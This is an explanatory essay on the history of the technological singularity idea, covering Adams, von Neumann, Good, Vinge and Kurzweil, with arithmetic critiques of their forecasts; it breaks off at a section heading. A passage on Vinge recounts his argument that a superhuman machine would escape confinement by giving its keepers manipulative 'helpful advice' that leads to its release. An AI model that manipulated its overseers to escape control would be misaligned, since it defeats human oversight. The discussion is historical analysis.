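# The technological singularity as a contracting timescale of change

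## What is the idea that history is speeding up toward a singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which change becomes so fast, or so deep, that earlier ways of understanding human affairs stop working. The usual picture is a timeline on which the gaps between great changes shrink from many thousands of years to decades, then to years, and finally to nothing. In most versions, a posthuman civilisation follows. Its members descend from humans or were built by them, but have changed so much that human limits no longer apply to them.

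The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present name, and his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is its classic statement. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized it by proposing a law that each stage of technology speeds up the next. Both men expected artificial intelligence to cause the singularity. But the underlying idea is older than the electronic computer, and its older forms have little to do with thinking machines.

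The word "singularity" has also acquired too many meanings. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature, including accelerating growth, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, and the replacement of humanity by posthumans. He noted that writers often combine several of these, although one may happen without another.

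### Four claims in one

The idea that history is speeding up toward a singularity joins four claims:

- change is accelerating;
- the acceleration leads to a particular date or threshold;
- what follows the threshold is posthuman;
- on the way there, generations grow further apart in outlook and experience, and older people turn against the changes.

Each can be true while the others are false. A quantity can keep growing faster without becoming infinite on any particular date. Progress can also cross a threshold without accelerating. Sandberg gives the example of machine intelligence that rises by the same amount every year and passes a fixed human level, after which people are no longer the most intelligent things on the planet.

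A threshold also doesn't have to lead to anything strange. In another of Sandberg's nine meanings, the singularity is only the moment when growth is fastest, before it slows down, and ordinary humans could live both before and after it. Posthumans might come about through small modifications over thousands of years, without a singularity. Generations might drift apart in any society that changes quickly, whether or not the pace is still rising. They might also stay close in an accelerating society if the old adapt as readily as the young.

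Some versions of the idea are incompatible with each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argued in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that the claims about acceleration, unpredictability and self-improving intelligence support one another when stated mildly but tend to conflict when stated strongly. Someone who extends a smooth curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is forecasting a world that on Vinge's view nobody can forecast. They are also assuming that progress will keep to its old curve after faster minds have taken over the research. Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others.

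### Doubling time

"Accelerating" is ambiguous, as an old example shows. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) chose the ocean steamer as a simple measure of progress. In 1905 anyone could, for a small sum, hire the use of 30,000 steam horsepower to cross the ocean. Adams halved that figure for each earlier decade and arrived at 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough for his purposes.

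In chronological order, the horsepower figures are 234, 469, 938, 1,875, 3,750, 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000. The doubling time, which is the time a growing quantity takes to double, was ten years throughout. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential growth. A person counting horsepower would still say that ships were improving ever faster, because the first decade added about 234 horsepower and the last added 15,000.

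Another century at the same rate would multiply the 30,000 by 1,024 and give a ship of about 31 million horsepower. That figure is unrealistic but finite, and exponential growth stays finite at every date. No year on the curve is special, because each decade doubles the one before it. A growth curve points to a particular date only if its doubling time shrinks, say from ten years to five and then to two and a half, as it does in hyperbolic growth. Much of the disagreement about the singularity is about which of these two patterns the record contains.

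### Henry Adams and the square root of history

Adams believed that the doubling time had shrunk, and his argument depends on this, but it was partly a guess. World coal output, he wrote, had doubled about once a decade from 1840 to 1900, and by the end of that period each ton was giving three to four times the power it had given at the start. He had no such figures for the centuries before 1800. He proposed a doubling period of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and tentatively carried the same rate back to 1400, acknowledging that until the experts agreed "theory may assume what it likes".

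All four claims appear in *A Law of Acceleration*, at least in outline. Adams thought that one more generation of growth at the current rate would require "a new social mind". He predicted that an American living in the year 2000 would control unlimited power and would be "a sort of God compared with any former creation of nature". He also thought that the old could no longer teach the young. In his view, the Americans of 1800 had been foolish to try to educate those of 1900, and the next attempt would be even blinder. He recalled that men who were elderly in the 1840s had died believing that growth would soon level off. They were wrong about change, which is different from being hostile to it. Adams himself, in his sixties and by his own account timid about motor cars, asked only to be the new American's pupil.

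In 1909 Henry Adams tried to give an actual date in his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which his brother Brooks published posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, where a substance can change abruptly between ice, water and steam. He suggested that human thought had changed in the same way. In its religious phase, it explained the world by unseen powers. It entered a mechanical phase around 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. The dynamo and the discovery of radium marked the start of an electric phase, and he expected an "ethereal" phase to follow, in which thought would deal only with itself, as pure mathematics and metaphysics.

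He first tried to time these phases using the acceleration of a comet falling toward the sun, but found it far too slow. He estimated that the force available to society had grown a thousandfold, or ten doublings, between 1800 and 1900. So he turned to electricity and took from it a "law of squares", in which the average speed of each phase is the square of the speed before it. He reasoned that the duration of each phase would therefore be the square root of the duration before it.

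Adams dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900, or 300 years. The religious phase before it must then have lasted 300 squared, or 90,000 years, a figure he admitted might not suit a physicist. The electric phase should last the square root of 300, which he put at about seventeen and a half years, and so end in 1917. The ethereal phase should last the square root of 17.5, or a little over four years, so thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

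Adams allowed that the mechanical phase might go on for another hundred years, which would make it 400 years long and end it in 2000. The electric phase would then last the square root of 400, or 20 years, to 2020. The next phase would last the square root of 20, or about four and a half years, which gives his alternative date of about 2025. After that, he suggested, thought might settle into an indefinitely long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change of a worm into a butterfly.

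Thought did not reach its limit in 1921. Adams's later date, 2025, has been received more favorably, and the Hudson Institute's *Our Singular Century* describes ChatGPT as having beaten his prediction by a few years. The match deserves very little weight, because Adams got 2025 by moving one boundary by a round hundred years, and moving it by fifty would have given a date in the 1970s.

A worse fault in the arithmetic is that its answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so a historian who counted in months would end the electric phase after five years, in 1905. One who counted in centuries would take the square root of 3 and end it in about 2073. There is no theoretical reason to count in years. The rule also doesn't lead to a final date. If Adams had not chosen to stop at the four-year ethereal phase, the next phases would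 have lasted two years, then 1.4, then 1.2, and never less than one.

He might not have minded, since he had said in 1904 that any other formula would do as well as the formula of squares, and in 1909 he left it to the physicists to find the right one. The form of the argument survives. A writer divides the past into stages, finds a ratio between their lengths and projects it forward.

### Von Neumann's remark

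The word "singularity" came into the discussion through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that together these made it look as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life as we know it could not continue.

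The report is a one-sentence paraphrase by Ulam. It contains no date, no mechanism, and no mention of intelligent machines. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it doesn't settle toward any of them, or toward infinity. Ulam did not say whether he or von Neumann had that exact sense in mind. If so, the image is of a pattern breaking down rather than a curve shooting upward.

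Von Neumann's own writing is a better guide to what worried him. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann (1955) described an industrial revolution made of cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, each of which made the other two more effective. He also observed that faster technology had mostly not made things happen in less time, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. Instead, states, armies and markets did larger things in the same time as before, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of shrinking intervals.

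That outlet was now closing because the earth is finite. Nuclear weapons showed this most plainly, since even the largest country would be too small to absorb an attack in a future war. Von Neumann expected the crisis to grow between 1955 and 1980 far beyond anything earlier, and he wrote that "nobody can say" how it would end. Acceleration leads to a threshold here too, but the limit is set by the size of the planet, and any survivors would still be human.

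### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician Irving John Good began from a much narrower question. Once people have a good enough machine, wrote Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, they can set it to designing a better one, and at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the thought its lasting form. With one step that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made explicit, the argument goes like this:

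1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human being can.
4. If human beings designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it can design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can do the same in its turn, and so can the next. The result is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

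Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Sandberg and Chalmers both end their quotation just before that proviso. Good still wanted the machine built early, because he thought human survival depended on it. He guessed that it would use vast artificial neural circuitry and thought it more likely than not to appear before the end of the twentieth century. It did not, but this doesn't weaken his argument, which includes no timetable.

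The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. It assumes that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence doubles in a little over seven generations and goes on doubling. But if returns diminish, so that a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total improvement levels off at about 21 percent, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good said. Chalmers adds that the thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

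Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors and so complete each design cycle in less time. Either could occur without the other. Good's argument by itself is about how intelligent machines will become, so it allows for a slow intelligence explosion.

Vinge recognized the difference between von Neumann's idea and Good's. He wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. The evidence that matters depends on which version one means. Energy, weapons, trade and daily habits all bear on von Neumann's singularity, and a slowdown across most of them would count heavily against it. Nearly all of that is irrelevant to Good's version, because a single machine could set off an intelligence explosion even after ten thousand years of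 slow change.

Von Neumann and Good also differ over human time scales, which von Neumann took as fixed. In Good's account, machines take over the design work from people, so human reaction times no longer limit its speed. The changes von Neumann described in the way people live could set parents and children at odds over decades, while a fast enough version of Good's explosion would be over before the children had grown up.

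## What did Vernor Vinge claim?

Vinge started from Good's intelligence explosion, put a date on it and tried to work out what people would notice beforehand. He wrote and spoke about it for some thirty years, becoming more cautious about what would follow but keeping the same date.

### From a magazine column to a novel

In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published the idea in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. He lists that column as his first attempt at the subject in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

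Vinge wrote in *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point nobody could see past, which he compared to the center of a black hole. As evidence, he cited his fellow science-fiction writers, some of whom he thought already felt the effect because they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. A writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

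Three years later he built a novel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), around the same idea. Its characters have travelled into the future in "bobbles", sealed spheres in which time stands still. *Put government in a museum*, a review of the book by Varga (1987), describes how the rest of humanity vanished in the middle of the 23rd century, while they were travelling, and how the survivors gather fifty million years later to found a colony.

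The survivors try to reconstruct the last years before the disappearance. As Stewart Brand (1999) summarizes the plot in *The Singularity*, innovations that had once taken years were arriving in months and then in days, and then the record stops. The timeline literally shrinks, but the explanation one character gives, quoted in the *Introduction* to the 2013 book *Singularities*, is about human intelligence. By 2200 people could increase intelligence itself. By about 2250 they could reach any goal that could be stated objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years after that there would still be goals, but not ones that earlier people could understand. The character calls this a Singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

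In an afterword, which Brand dates to 1985, Vinge predicted that the real event would come much sooner than in the story, within his readers' lifetimes.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge set out the full argument at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
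- links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge also took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. This reason is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would delay all three.

He then argued from evolution that greater minds would make progress faster. Natural selection is slow because it tests every variant in the real world, and animals can often adapt no faster than that. Humans can imagine the results of an action and discard bad ideas without trying them. Vinge thought this let them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from humans as much as humans differ from the lower animals.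 They would also use that speed to create still more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale".

He called the result an "exponential runaway", which undersells it, since the steps he described keep getting shorter.

Vinge's analogy supports his claim to the extent that trial and error did speed up when it moved from the world into the head, but it doesn't establish that all trial and error can move there. Nobody can yet simulate a clinical trial well enough to skip the real one, and a machine that designs a better chip has to wait for a factory to make it.

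Vinge thought prediction would fail because forecasts of human affairs assume that humans do the inventing, not just because change would be fast. In the interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary, he said that once something more intelligent does the inventing, the creative impetus no longer comes from people and the outcome becomes "in some sense unknowable". Very rapid invention by ordinary humans would not count as a singularity. In 1993 he expected such invention to bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

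### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs faster. A strongly superhuman mind differs in kind, in a way Vinge found hard to describe, so he used the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed. At a million times the normal rate, the dog would live through a thousand years in about nine hours, but Vinge doubted that those years would add up to any human insight.

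Vinge thought even weak superhumanity would let a machine escape any confinement. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Each of the masters' days would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release.

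The two halves of his argument rest on different kinds of superhumanity. The claim that progress will speed up requires only the weak kind, because it is about running simulations faster. The claim that nobody can foresee the result requires the strong kind, because very fast human minds would still want things that people want. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, came close to granting this when he discussed uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. He wrote that uploads that merely ran faster "would not become much greater within themselves", although outsiders would see a form of superhumanity. A singularity based only on speed could therefore arrive without the unknowable future that gave the idea its name.

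### Intelligence amplification

Vinge thought that enhancing human intelligence, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably an easier way to create a superhuman mind than the AI project most people imagined. He argued that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so adding to human abilities should be easier than first working out what humans are and then building a machine that matches them.

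Vinge defined intelligence amplification broadly, counting every improvement in people's ability to find and share information as some increase over natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His list of projects included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, network access away from a desk, and experiments that would give animal embryos access to artificial neural structures while their brains were growing. He thought the internet was moving faster than anything else on the list and might produce the Singularity first.

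Phones have since brought the second of those projects to most of the world. Implants remain mostly medical, and the largest gains in machine ability have come from AI research, the reverse of the order he thought likely. The two approaches are also harder to separate than they were in 1993, because a person who works with an AI assistant is using amplification in his sense.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer approach, but he admitted that he could not show that it was. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplification would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people have evolved over millions of years to be competitive, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

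### Competition

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He used the same reasoning against building rules of conduct into the machines. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favor the more dangerous models.

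This is a good argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against everyone stopping together. Vinge said progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it, but he didn't examine whether those governments could inspect one another, or how many factories they would have to watch. The argument also depends on whoever builds the machine being able to keep the advantage, yet Vinge thought nobody could keep the machine confined.

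In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge described the worst case. Two states, each convinced that the first superhuman intelligence will bring final victory, spy on each other with ever better technology, and in the last hours of the race both take enormous risks. He thought this might cause human extinction. But he also thought people had some influence over the outcome. He wrote that they start the avalanche and can choose where to push, although it may not be clear which push is the right one.

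### The symptoms he expected

Vinge named several changes that people should see as the singularity approached. They can be compared with the world of December 2026, though he gave a measure for hardly any of them.

Vinge predicted that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small elite did truly productive work and predictions of technological unemployment finally came true. In 1998 he added that the unemployment had to be persistent, not just the result of jobs moving to new sectors. The automation of higher-level work is well under way, since AI systems now do much of the programming, translation and drafting that people trained for years to do. Lasting unemployment across whole economies has not followed.

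**The spread of ideas.** Vinge recalled in 1993 that when he began writing, it was easy to have ideas that took decades to enter the culture. The delay now seemed more like eighteen months, though he joked that he might just be losing his imagination with age. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a shorter version of the essay, keeps the general claim but omits the figure. He told Salon (1999) that his ideas from the early 1960s had often taken 20 or 30 years to happen, but there he was describing the time from an idea to a working technology, rather than the time an idea takes to enter the culture.

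No one can check a personal impression like this very strictly, but Vinge's own idea is a poor example of it. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces "the Singularity" from *Omni* in 1983 through science-fiction magazines and novels, and its citation from *The New Yorker* is from 2011, 28 years later. Products can spread much faster. ChatGPT became widely known within months of its release in 2022, but the idea of a computer that could hold a conversation was by then more than seventy years old.

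Vinge expected other artists to run into the difficulty that science-fiction writers already had. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacle once technology made any visual effect commonplace. Image and video generators have justified that worry, but it is about what pictures cost to make and has little to do with whether anyone can foresee the future.

In his 1998 replies, Vinge proposed software that resembles living things as a sign of the Singularity. He would bet against the Singularity if programming remained a branch of engineering, with deterministic methods. If builders of very powerful systems turned to nondeterministic, biological approaches, he thought it was probably on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms.

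This is the most successful of his predictions. Neural networks, which take their name and rough design from the brain, began to dominate AI research around 2012, within his range. Their makers train them on data instead of writing their rules, and then have to study them to find out what they do. The prediction is also the most useful sign on the list because he chose it to distinguish two futures, whereas automated office work and cheap video would appear in any world with good software, whether or not a runaway followed.

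Vinge claimed that the most effective research organizations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. AI agents have begun to do some of their work, but the leading laboratories still compete fiercely to hire them.

Vinge expected the singularity to arrive faster than any earlier technical revolution and thought it might surprise even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He thought the posthuman era might begin a month or two later, or even a day or two later. He still took the possibility of such a rapid change seriously in a 2008 essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In the passage that Gizmodo reproduced, he based it partly on how fast malicious software can spread and partly on the rise of humans among the animals. AI has so far improved through a long series of public models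 released a few months apart, which is fast for an industry but much more gradual than the arrival Vinge imagined.

### The 1998 discussion

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson explains that he thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed on an email list from 6 to 20 September.

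Some contributors disliked the word "singularity" because it suggests that something becomes infinite. Vinge agreed that this was probably the word's greatest weakness and said he hadn't meant that. He had taken the term from general relativity, as an image of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. His version therefore doesn't depend on a growth curve that reaches infinity on a finite date.

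The objections about speed were more serious. Hanson argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain may be harder to get, even for a more intelligent engineer. Average IQ scores had risen for most of a century, and computers had made chip designers far more capable, yet chips had kept improving at a steady rate. He also argued that cheaper thinking would give the economy a single jump in output rather than a permanently higher rate of growth. The philosopher Max More pointed out that a superintelligent machine would still have to wait for experiments, find money and work with slower people and organizations. He expected progress to surge over years or decades.

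Vinge had no model to counter this. He expected a very fast transition, mostly by analogy with past progress, though he wrote that a slow one would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for it. Hanson had the stronger argument. He identified the step that Chalmers later called the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence leads to proportionately better design, and the steady pace of chip improvement is evidence against a simple link between the two. That evidence is not decisive, because humans were still doing most of the design work, so we can't tell from Hanson's examples what happens when machines do all of it.

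Critics most often objected to a different claim, that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge kept this intuition, but said that a more level-headed view had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He reduced his position to saying that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

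Neither point includes a speed, and the only hint of a date is "another few years". Hanson complained on the list that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his more dramatic opinions about timing. The complaint was fair, though the weaker claim is much easier to believe.

As of 15 September 1998, Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff, meaning an extremely sudden transition, that began among vast numbers of small networked devices. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gradual merging of humanity and its machines into one larger organism. A single AI built in a laboratory was not among his top four.

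### If it never happens

From the start, Vinge had tried to describe a world in which he was wrong. In 1993 he thought the sign would be hardware performance beginning to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would "wake up". They would probably see this as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

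One of those curves did flatten in the mid-2000s, when processor clock speeds stopped climbing. But the cause was heat, not a failure to automate design, and manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by running many processors side by side.

By 1998 he had moved the likely obstacle from hardware to software. He called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", Moore's law being the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip. The Counterpoint holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware:

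effectiveness = *k* × log(hardware power)

Under this rule, each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount to what the software can do, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in results. Hardware a million times as powerful as at the start supports software only twice as effective as hardware a thousand times as powerful does. Vinge stressed that he was not asserting this as a true principle and that he had no way to measure effectiveness. He imagined analysts in 2050 citing such a law to explain why the failure had been obvious all along.

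In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described how progress could stall before the Singularity. Software projects try to exploit more powerful hardware and fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can hide the failures. Customers see no reason to buy faster machines that nobody can program properly. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails without reaching any physical limit. Research that depended on each new generation of computers then stagnates too. Vinge called these years the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes, asking where the Singularity was. Instead, developers have since found uses for all the computing power the industry could make, and demand for advanced chips has risen.

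Most of the talk was about the thousands of years that might follow such a failure. Vinge described three possibilities: a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, a long golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a "Wheel of Time" in which disasters repeatedly set civilization back. He found the Wheel much more plausible than the golden age, and considered self-sufficient settlements in space the best hope for long-term survival.

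He also recommended research into longer life, and rejected the idea that large numbers of old people would deaden society. He said nobody has yet met very old people who are still physically young. Such people might be as useful as the first 35- to 65-year-olds were to early human tribes, and someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has a reason to care about that future.

Vinge gave the talk as an exercise and still regarded the Singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. Vinge (2005) had made the same judgment two years earlier, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, but added that it was "not at all a sure thing".

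### The forecast for 2005 to 2030

Vinge based his date largely on the trend in computer hardware. He reported that participants at an August 1992 workshop disagreed about how far computers were from the raw power of a human brain. One minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand of that power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computation than most people believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. The majority accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032.

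A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, and a factor of ten billion is about 33. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, machines would match the brain around 2007 on the first estimate and 2042 on the second. Vinge doubted the doubling would continue long enough in the second case. His own range falls just within the majority's.

Vinge made two forecasts. He wrote that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would be created within the next thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. Because AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions for thirty years, he also gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that he still kept to that schedule.

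The thirty-year version of Vinge's prediction failed, unless one lowers the standard for superhuman intelligence. His 2007 talk defined it as surpassing humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". No AI system does so as of December 2026, although the strongest outperform nearly everyone at some kinds of intellectual work, including parts of mathematics. He also expected the human era to end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived, and it has not ended.

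Vinge's dated prediction of the singularity is still unresolved. He was right that it would not happen before 2005, and his later limit, 2030, is four years away. A 25-year range is generous, but many forecasters have used wider ones and still been wrong. His prediction looks considerably better now than when he repeated it in 2010.

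## What did Ray Kurzweil claim?

Ray Kurzweil came to the singularity through his work as an inventor. He had found that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, even when the engineers get them to work. An inventor has to design for the components that will be on sale when the product is ready, several years ahead. To predict these, Kurzweil began to chart how fast computers, memory and communications were improving, as he recalled in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

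Kurzweil based his argument on his charts, whereas Vinge had reasoned from what superhuman minds would do. Kurzweil treated superhuman machines as one more result of a trend older than humanity.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, proposed that evolution speeds itself up, and that technology continues biological evolution by faster means. The mechanism is feedback, in which each stage produces more capable methods that the next stage uses. DNA gave living things a way to record the results of evolutionary experiments, which made later experiments faster. Today engineers use computers to design better computers. Kurzweil concluded that the rate of progress grows exponentially.

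In a second feedback, people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, but by 2005 it took in more than a trillion dollars a year and had correspondingly large research budgets. Kurzweil expected this feedback to increase the rate of exponential growth, shortening the doubling time.

He uses "paradigm" to mean a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. Each paradigm follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then very little as it nears its limits. According to the law, a new paradigm then takes over, and the successive S-curves join into one continuing exponential.

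Kurzweil put the two feedbacks into a small model of computing. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then added *N*, the amount people spend on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially too:

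d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*

The growth rate of knowledge is now *c*₁*c*₂*N*, which rises as spending rises. Knowledge therefore grows double exponentially, and its doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil made an algebra mistake, so the growth rate in his final formula rises only linearly, but his assumptions do lead to double exponential growth.

The model's assumptions are its weak part. It assumes each new piece of knowledge is as easy to find as the last, which economists who think research is getting harder would dispute. Spending on computing can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever. The equations also don't produce a new paradigm when the old one runs out. Kurzweil relied on history for that, mainly the four times it had happened in computing. But new paradigms don't arrive in every field. Airliners became faster for decades, but today's are no faster than those of the 1960s.

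### Moore's law and the 49 machines

Moore's law is the best-known exponential trend in technology. In Kurzweil's account, Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel noted in the mid-1970s that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months. Smaller circuits also ran faster, because electrons had less far to travel. Twice as many transistors running twice as fast gave four times the computing power in two years, equivalent to doubling every year.

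Kurzweil wanted to show that this trend was older than the integrated circuit. He took 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted how many instructions per second each delivered for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which are the only paradigm Moore's law describes.

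Kurzweil's best evidence is that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. On a scale where exponential growth appears as a straight line, the plot curved upward. The growth continued through four complete changes of technology, so a law about transistors can't explain it.

Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. Three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would then become the sixth paradigm. But in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he still described the transistor's physical limits as being in the future, and nanotubes have not replaced silicon.

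The doubling time is a more important test of Kurzweil's prediction than the material. According to Kurzweil's 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings, or one every sixteen months, which is the figure Kurzweil gives.

Growth in computing power did slow down, though. In 2005 Kurzweil said that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, and he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. The formula he had fitted to the twentieth-century machines implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, some twenty times the gain he later reported. The two series may not measure computing in the same way, but the difference is large. One likely reason is that processor clock speeds stalled, which removed one of the two gains behind the yearly doubling. The record since 2005 supports exponential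 growth, but not the faster kind in which the doubling time shrinks.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil also says that the overall pace of technical progress, which he calls the paradigm shift rate, doubles about every decade. From this he derived his most famous figure, that progress in the twenty-first century will equal roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

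The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the world made one year of progress per year in 2000. If the rate doubles every decade, it reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches at its close gives

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This overstates the total, because the rate gets that high only at the end of each decade. Counting each decade at its opening rate understates it, and gives 10,230 years. The accurate method is to let the rate rise continuously:

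(10 / ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Kurzweil also claimed that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years. He uses the same shortcut, counting ten years at a rate of 2, ten at 4 and five at 8, which adds up to 100 years of progress.

| Counting method | Progress in the first 25 years | Progress in the whole century |
|---|---|---|
| Opening rates | 50 years | 10,230 years |
| Continuous | 67 years | about 14,800 years |
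| Closing rates | 100 years | 20,460 years |

The choice of method changes the answer by at most a factor of two, which is the growth Kurzweil assumes in one decade. Whether the doubling lasts matters far more. Kurzweil (2005), in *Kurzweil's Law*, told an audience to expect 10,000 years of progress in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100, so half of the total would come in the final decade. If the pace held steady from 2050 onward, the century would contain about 2,200 years of progress by his way of counting.

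The 25-year claim can already be checked against one of Kurzweil's own examples. In 2001 he described a Nobel Prize winner's prediction that self-replicating nanotechnology would not appear for a hundred years. Kurzweil thought this estimate reasonable at the current rate of progress, so he expected the machines in 25 calendar years, by 2026. Nobody has built them. Continuous counting would move the date to about 2031.

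Another of his illustrations has misled readers. In 2005 he wrote that the progress of the twentieth century equalled about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the world would make the same amount again in fourteen years, and then again in seven. The historian Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, took this to mean that every interval is half the one before. On that reading, after fifteen steps, about 27 years on, the world would make a twentieth century's worth of progress in roughly eight hours.

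A rate that doubles every decade doesn't lead to the result that Bess rightly calls absurd. The intervals would be about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, shrinking by a smaller proportion each time.

### Why 2045?

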